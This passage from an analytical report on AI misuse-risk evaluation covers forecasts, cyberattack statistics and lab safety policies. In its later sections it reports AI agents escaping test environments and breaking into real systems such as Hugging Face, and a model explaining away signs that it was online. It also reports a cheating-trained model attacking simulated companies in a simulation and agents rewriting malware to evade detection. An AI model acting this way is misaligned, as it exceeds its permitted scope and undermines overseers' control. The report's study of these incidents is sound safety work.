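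The groups agreed more on their totals than on their reasons. Respondents disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to launch such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. If people reach similar totals from incompatible assumptions, some of the agreement is luck. Halstead and Righetti also asked about total damage from all worms without further AI progress, and got answers about ten times higher than the historical record implies. They gave these answers less weight because they considered them implausible. They may be right, but giving less weight to the answers that fit worst also makes the overall results look more consistent.

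### Distance to harm

The obstacles to causing harm depend on the actor. Exploits are a bottleneck for a moderately skilled hacker, for example, but a leading intelligence agency can already write its own. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, centers on this difference. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate that an actor reaches by climbing a ladder, whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff, infrastructure and access. Every actor starts with some of these rungs, and AI can add others. The gap that remains is the actor's distance to harm. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how severe it is.

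The same model can therefore pose very different risks depending on who uses it. It can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it can't supply centrifuges or uranium, so it may help a state with a civilian nuclear programme much more than it helps an amateur. It can write propaganda, but it can't give the user an audience. Nearly every step of a cyberattack is digital, so a model can supply most of what an attacker needs. CSIS wants evaluators to name the outcome, the actor and the bottleneck, and to measure how much the model changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the skill required. It also wants them to record which physical obstacles remain and whether defenders benefit too. It recommends comparing novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without the model.

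The account contains no probabilities and is mainly useful for deciding which ones to ask for. The ladder image can also mislead, because it suggests that every added rung brings the actor closer by the same amount. In the ransomware example, large improvements at two steps only tripled the chance of success, while an improvement at the third could multiply it by ten.

It is also unclear how to count attackers when the model itself is the attacker, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A stepwise estimate for that case would need the number of running copies and their tendency to exceed instructions, and propensity evaluations would have to measure that tendency.

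### Forecasting the laboratory trial

Forecasters skip most of these steps when they answer a direct question about harm. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

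Models already nearly met that last condition. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The fivefold rise in risk therefore depended heavily on whether good answers on a test lead to success in a laboratory. Active Site's trial, in which about half of the novices could use o3 and other models, provided partial evidence on this. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people before and after they saw the results.

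Parry and colleagues first asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Respondents | Number | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | between the other groups | between the other groups |
| Virology experts | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% |
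| Actual result | – | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. Active Site had made the same mistake on a larger scale when it planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The virologists mainly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. Their median forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' implied that it would double.

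The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best also disagreed widely, with a median of 0.18% and a middle half from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

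Parry and colleagues also asked what respondents would conclude if a repeat of the trial with newer models found 25% success with AI and 5% without. For that fivefold uplift, the median outbreak forecast slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. This smaller increase is consistent with a fivefold uplift if novices of this kind account for about a third of the original risk. Their 0.1% would become 0.5%, while the other 0.2%, from accidents and skilled attackers, would stay the same, though respondents need not have reasoned this way. If half the participants succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%.

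### Whether the results brought people together

After people with very different views saw the results of the same trial, the middle half of their outbreak forecasts covered a substantially narrower range. This is direct evidence on one of the main hopes for repeated testing, which is that it will give people a shared picture of the risk.

The trial may not have been the cause, because respondents also saw each other's forecasts. Someone who had answered 3% and learned that most people said less than 1% had a reason to lower their forecast regardless of the trial results. The survey had no group that saw only the trial results or only the other forecasts, so nobody can separate the two effects. A future survey could easily separate them by randomly assigning people to see one or the other.

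The range could also have narrowed because 12 people dropped out. If all of them had given high estimates, the new upper quartile would be at what had been about the 63rd percentile, even if nobody had changed their mind. If the dropouts had come equally from both extremes, the effect would be smaller. Dropouts alone probably can't explain a large narrowing, but they could explain part of it.

Agreement among the respondents also doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so respondents whose forecasts converged because of it may have inferred more than it could show. After seeing the results, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. That is a narrow range for a forecast about models that did not yet exist when the trial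 took place, and the answers could all be wrong in the same direction.

In a survey by Halstead and Righetti that ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to give moderately skilled hackers the ability to write top-quality exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative and find it difficult to rule out that a version of Mythos without safeguards, released for anyone to download, would already give these hackers that ability.

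Also, the people who agreed had volunteered to state probabilities and revise them. Anthropic had hoped that test results would persuade governments and rival companies, whose incentives are quite different from those of the volunteers.

### Guesses that look exact

Critics can fairly object that these estimates are guesses stated too precisely. Experts have never seen an AI-assisted pandemic, and readers may trust a figure of 0.3% more than the word "unlikely" even when it is based on no more knowledge. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy, because the results can depend on poorly supported assumptions. Adding steps to such a model may make its estimates worse even if it looks more scientific.

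Halstead and Righetti accept that people tend to put too much weight on numbers, but argue that the alternative is intuition, which has the same biases and makes them harder to see. Two people who both call worms "a serious risk" may not realise that they disagree. Once they write down numbers, they may find that only one of them expects states to hold back, and they can look for evidence about that.

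People can also score numerical forecasts later. Parry and colleagues could score predictions of the trial as soon as it ended, but outbreak forecasts are nearly impossible to score. Suppose one person estimates a 0.3% chance of an outbreak each year, another estimates 1.5%, and a year passes without one. The first gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second 98.5%, so the year favours the first estimate by odds of only 1.012 to 1. At that rate, it would take about 57 years without an outbreak to double the odds in favour of the first estimate. Waiting for an outbreak would give stronger evidence, but too late for the forecast to be useful.

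Forecasters can build a track record on the earlier steps in the path to harm, such as benchmark scores, trial results and the dates when abilities appear, but a good record on these doesn't show that their forecasts of deaths are accurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether conclusions hold when the uncertain inputs change, and building several models with different structures. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ tenfold while both models still rank the same safeguard first.

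For some decisions, a rough figure is enough. If a worm-capable model would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year in expected damage, a safeguard that prevents a tenth of it is worth $100 million to $1 billion a year. A developer that could add the safeguard for $20 million wouldn't need a better estimate. It is harder to use such estimates to justify releasing a model without safeguards, because each risk model covers only the routes to harm its builders chose, and the total may omit an important one. Halstead and Righetti conclude only that companies should test for the ability to write such exploits and consider protections if it appears. Their median respondents expected both safeguards on a company-controlled model and a four-month head start for defenders to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

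## What is seen after release

Once people are using a model, developers and governments can compare forecasts of harm with what actually happens. Developers record the misuse they find on their platforms and the accounts they ban, while governments collect incident reports and count attacks. Cyberattacks provide the best test of whether evaluations predicted harm, because they are common, victims often notice them, and some countries require companies to report data breaches.

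### What a developer can see

A company that runs a model on its own computers can examine what users ask and block their access. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That figure is a poor measure of dangerous misuse, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of its terms, including its rules about which countries it serves. A higher figure the next year could result from more abuse, more customers or better detection.

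Detection works best on material that somebody has already identified. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, 12,614 of which came from matching files against known abuse images. No comparable list exists for conversations about viruses or computer networks, many of which are innocent, so developers have to rely on classifiers and human judgement.

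Misuse reports cover far fewer cases in much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. In another case, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. According to the news outlet WDBO, Anthropic also found people trying to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

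Anthropic judges that a year earlier, campaigns like the criminal and espionage ones would have needed many skilled operators. This claim about uplift has no comparison group, since nobody ran the same campaigns without Claude. Anthropic also picked the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is.

The bigger limitation is that Anthropic sees only the use of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. An attacker can run an open-weight model on private hardware, which leaves the developer with no logs to read and no account to ban. One criminal in Anthropic's report instead used a victim's stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, for about three weeks. The developer receives every request made with such a key, but the requests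 appear to come from a legitimate customer.

How much AI-assisted hacking the large developers can see depends on which models attackers prefer. In July 2026, an expert interviewed for Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) thought hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models required more skill and computing power. If so, the large developers could probably see a good share of this hacking in July. By November, it was much less certain that they could.

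### The rise in cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using frameworks that let AI agents carry out an intrusion. People had built these frameworks to test their own defences, and attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agents exploited known kinds of weakness, which they searched for quickly, exhaustively and at little cost. Martin gives no figure for the rise.

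Japan does have figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts the reports that companies filed about unauthorised access to personal data:

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

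The total was 2,094, compared with 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose fivefold between September and October, too abruptly to be a continuation of the summer's growth.

A fivefold rise in reports may overstate the rise in attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can produce many reports. When a company gives its customers' data to a contractor and someone breaks into the contractor's systems, both firms may report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a survey by the MM Research Institute, which found that breaches at providers of cloud services for businesses rose from fewer than 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. One attack that month, on a service run by the company Plaid, led to breaches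 affecting about 2,200 companies, which is more than the total number of reports the regulator received between April and mid-October.

Other features of the data make the count too low. The regulator left out reports from finance and telecommunications firms, and companies can only report breaches they have discovered. The count also doesn't record whether attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff, says only that AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches.

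In the United States, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI links the shift towards automated attacks to one framework, Artex, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The NCSC also named Artex as the framework then getting the most attention. The British and American agencies share intelligence, so their accounts are probably not independent. Together with the Japanese figures, however, they make it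 very likely that attacks really did increase in the autumn of 2026.

### Whether the tests predicted it

Tests had shown for some time that models were becoming good at hacking, and most of Murray and colleagues' scenarios implied more damage. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months.

The predicted rise in attacks was not apparent over the summer. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive predicted an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts still saw no increase in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise'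 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency announced a rise that had begun in September, so anyone scoring the forecasts in early November would have marked them down too soon.

The attacks that the NCSC described used familiar weaknesses and cheap models, so the rise also came by a different route from the one that worried evaluators most. Much of the concern was about the strongest models finding new flaws, which is why Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April. Halstead and Righetti's worm model also depends on very high-quality exploits.

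Capability evaluations mostly measure how likely an attempt is to succeed, but the NCSC's account suggests that the number of attempts changed at least as much as their success rate. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and automation lets attackers make 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000, successful break-ins rise from 1 to 10, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A benchmark that reports only the share of tasks solved would not show this change, but one that also recorded the cost of each attempt might.

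The NCSC made the most accurate forecast. In 2025 it predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones, as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It also expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The agency correctly predicted how attacks would happen, which was riskier than predicting that there would be more of them. It considered attackers' money and expertise as well as what models could do.

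#### Which release decisions mattered

Which decisions matter depends on whether cheap open models or resold access caused most of the rise. If open models did, restricting the strongest closed models would have done little to prevent it, and the decisions that mattered were the earlier ones to publish weights. If resold access did, the companies that sell access need better ways to check customers and notice stolen keys.

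The frameworks also contributed to the rise, because they can make a model more dangerous months after its release, much as Project Naptime's tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score. The large number of patches may also have contributed, because a patch shows where the flaw was, and Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit flaws before everyone has installed the fix. It isn't clear from the public accounts how much each of these causes contributed.

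The recorded number of AI-assisted attacks may also be misleading because some attacks are easier to detect than others. The NCSC says that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to spot, so investigators may notice AI-assisted attacks more readily than quiet ones by human experts. It warns that later frameworks may be stealthier, in which case the recorded number could fall while the real number rose.

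### Eleven months without filters

Developers have no steady stream of biological weapons attacks to compare with their forecasts, so they rely on their safeguards and on records of attempted misuse. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had lacked both for a large group of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the disclosure, which appeared in the company's risk report, a periodic assessment of all its models.

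Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate their answers. In May 2025, it first deployed models with filters to block help with biological weapons, but the filters did not run on the contractors' platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges there during that period. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

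Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

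This is reassuring, though less so for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor, and their requests would have looked like ordinary work. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and 35 of the 378 were real misuse, the sample would have had about a 5% chance of including none of the 35.

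Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Even so, it raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

It makes sense to raise the estimate of residual risk after finding a gap in the filters, even without evidence of misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that filters stop 95% of attackers wherever they run, and that there is a 10% chance of an undiscovered gap that lets every attacker through. On average, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%, of attackers get through. If finding one gap raises the estimated chance of another to 30%, the average more than doubles, to 33.5%.

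Anthropic's own monitoring also missed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to several models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

### Incidents that evaluations caused

Developers remove safeguards from models to test them, so the tests themselves can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems. An outside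 evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and the prompts told the models they had no internet access.

The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of times a model had this unintended access at 141,006, and doubts that a company that missed it would notice other problems. The behaviour occurred in three of those runs, or about one in 47,000, so there was roughly a 2% chance that it would appear in a propensity evaluation with 1,000 runs.

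The incidents are stronger evidence about capability than most test results, because the models got into real systems rather than imitations. They are harder to interpret as evidence about propensity. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models were reckless and explained away signs that the internet was real. It also blames the set-up, since a model that has been told it is offline has some reason to think a website is part of the exercise. In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing these and similar incidents. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but wanted to reflect the uncertainty.

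Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own. When they resumed, the rules for testers were much stricter:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, so that people can fix any weaknesses.
- Testers confirm that the task can be solved, because models look for other routes when it can't.
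- The prompt states what the model may not do, instead of making claims about its surroundings.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

The problem continued despite these rules. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported further unintended actions by models on real websites, and Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also brought outside evaluators into the company by the end of November.

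Safer tests may reveal less. A model without internet access can't look up a technique that a real attacker's model would find, so its score may be further below its true ability. If the prompt forbids leaving the test environment, the test measures whether the model obeys an explicit rule and gives little information about what it would do without one. Simulations can recover some of this information. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated scenarios that drew on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated outside companies. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same hacking scenarios, although they may have recognised the simulation.

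### When nobody records any harm

Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their outputs). Such a result could mean that the model is unable to help malicious users, the safeguards are working, few people are attempting misuse, or misuse is going undetected.

Suppose the expected number of recorded cases in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that the model can help, the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and the chance that somebody detects it. With invented normal values of 100, 50%, 20% and 50%, that gives five recorded cases a year. Each row of the table changes one of these values so that the expected number falls to 0.1.

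| What is different | Recorded cases per year | Actual cases per year | Actual cases without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can help with only 1% of attempts | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Only 0.4% of attempts get past the safeguards | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Only 2 people try | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Only 1% of cases come to light | 0.1 | 10 | 50 |

In every row there is about a 90% chance that a year passes without a recorded case. A developer that saw such a year and removed its safeguards would cause little extra harm in the first and third rows, but a great deal in the second and fourth. In the fourth, it would already be missing ten cases a year.

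The Mythos models do so well on hacking tests that inability is the least plausible explanation. The safeguards may have worked. There may have been few opportunities for misuse, since Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations and Fable 5 had been available for less than three months. Misuse may also have gone undetected, particularly if attackers used stolen keys.

Each explanation calls for different evidence. Capability evaluations test whether the model could help, and attempts to defeat the safeguards show how often they fail. Counts of blocked requests roughly indicate how many people are trying, though they miss anyone who uses another company's model. To measure detection, a developer can plant known cases of misuse and see how many its monitoring finds. Anthropic's red-teamers had in effect already done this on the contractor platforms. If they produced 400 seriously harmful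 conversations and Sonnet 5 flagged 378, the search missed 5.5% of them. If they produced 4,000, it missed more than 90%, and finding no clear misuse among the other contractors would be very weak evidence that there was none.

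## Company policies that tie results to decisions

Test scores, trials, forecasts and misuse records often leave a developer unsure how dangerous a model is. The developer's next step depends partly on rules it wrote before it had the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds in advance, but they differ on what must happen when a model reaches one, and Anthropic has changed its requirements the most.

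### Anthropic's fixed safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version built on the original plan, tied each threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). All Anthropic models had to meet ASL-2, which covers basic protection against misuse and opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that keeps criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights.

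| What the model can do | What version 2.2 required |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards and security |
| Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to define |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
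| Dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI | At least ASL-4 security |

Anthropic repeated full testing when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. It defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold rise in effective compute, which multiplies growth in computing power by gains in training efficiency. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also counted.

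If Anthropic couldn't show that a model fell well short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so an unclear result led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic followed this precautionary approach and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

Anthropic deliberately left the higher safety levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined, expecting to define them once it knew more about stronger models. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

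### The zone of ambiguity

Thresholds were also meant to persuade governments and rival companies, but they failed to. Anthropic partly blames a "zone of ambiguity", in which some of its models came close to a threshold and no test could settle whether they had passed it.

Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI, shows why more evidence didn't help much. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would still have had a 64% chance of finding no significant benefit. If AI had no effect at all, that chance would have been about 95%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should afterwards put the chance of a doubling at 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. That is too high for a developer to call the risk low, but it doesn't justify asking a competitor to hold back a model.

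This explains why thresholds failed to persuade other people. It explains far less well why Anthropic stopped tying them to fixed safeguards, because under version 2.2 Anthropic already responded to ambiguity by adding the safeguards. That worked at ASL-3, and Anthropic considered the burden reasonable.

Meeting the requirements of the higher levels was the harder problem. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A company that had promised such protection whenever it couldn't rule out a danger might have to stop on weak evidence while its competitors continued. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily,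 but thought this would defeat the purpose.

The main argument for the rewrite is therefore the burden the safeguards would place on a company that adopted them alone. Ambiguity makes the problem worse because it weakens the case for requiring other companies to adopt them too.

### Reports in place of fixed levels

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had revised it four times by July, and on 2 December the company still listed the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), as the newest.

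Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For models that could help create novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, roughly RAND's SL4. In 2025, Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4 itself at a comparable threshold.

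Anthropic publishes its goals for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades its own progress and can change the goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal that the company met early. Anthropic had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of defeating its own biological and chemical filters that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It reported finishing in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April.

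The risk report has largely replaced fixed levels. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each threat model, it must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of rival models.

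Two events call for a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both depend on Anthropic's judgement, whereas the old trigger was a number (though measuring effective compute takes judgement too). The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about an internal model, which may be some time after staff began using it. A company can therefore report a dangerous model late without breaking the rule if it was slow to recognise the danger.

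Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether its argument justifies going ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors.

#### When Anthropic promises to delay

Version 3.4 contains two firm commitments to delay development and deployment. Both apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning they have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

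| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until Anthropic's protections match or exceed theirs |
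| A careless competitor is close behind, or the evidence about competitors is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row probably describes the most likely situation. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice with the company.

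### The marginal-risk argument

These conditions rest on an argument about marginal risk. If one careful company stops while careless ones continue, most of the danger remains, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the strongest models or influence other companies. Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The argument that one more model adds little risk can be correct for each company and still leave the total risk unaddressed. Suppose an attacker tries equally capable models from five companies, and each company's filters have an independent 20% chance of failing. The attacker has a 67% chance of getting past at least one company's filters. If one company withdraws its model, that chance falls to 59%, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds only 8 percentage points. But those five contributions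 add up to 41 points, and no company's analysis accounts for the other 26. With ten companies, the total rises to 89% while each company's share falls below 3 points, so each release becomes easier to justify as the total risk grows.

Under Anthropic's rules, if the company judges that the industry as a whole imposes a high level of risk, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

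Requiring the trust's approval is a real check, since it takes the final decision away from the two executives who would otherwise make it. But someone has to decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role or only a partial one, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means. Letting the trust decide which reports need its approval would better protect it against a lenient reading of the policy.

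OpenAI had already allowed for a similar argument in April 2025, when it wrote in its updated framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company as saying it would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective. That promise matters most, since a company that removed its filters because a rival had none, as in the example above, could easily pass a test based on its effect on total risk.

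### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has kept a closer link between thresholds and safeguards. A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group bases its advice on two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work.

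| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a new assessment | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model | Each frontier model release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
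| What a crossed threshold requires | A fixed set of safeguards | An argument about the remaining risk, and the safeguards in Anthropic's own plan | Safeguards before deployment (High) or during development (Critical) |
| Is there a promise to pause? | Yes, if the required safeguards are missing | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | In effect, if a Critical model lacks adequate safeguards |

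OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, had the same gap as ASL-4. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. About sixteen months after the update, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking, and it then had to work out much of the response while the model was in development.

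*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a new version of the framework because most of the existing text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its models. In the meantime, whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires automated classifiers to check the model's internal activity as it produces each token. The aim is to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the checks add about 20% to the computing needed. The model that broke into Hugging Face had run without such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it.

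The new rule is easier to apply than an absolute threshold because engineers only need to know whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, not whether it could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Repeated benchmarks are best suited to this kind of comparison. But the rule could also cover many models that pose little danger, and each would require a fifth more computing.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets warning levels below them, an arrangement that Bova and colleagues' model of testing delays supports. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company aimed to test again after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or adopt additional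 protocols. By the third version, from September 2025, it reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the external launch of a model that had reached a relevant level. It extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities.

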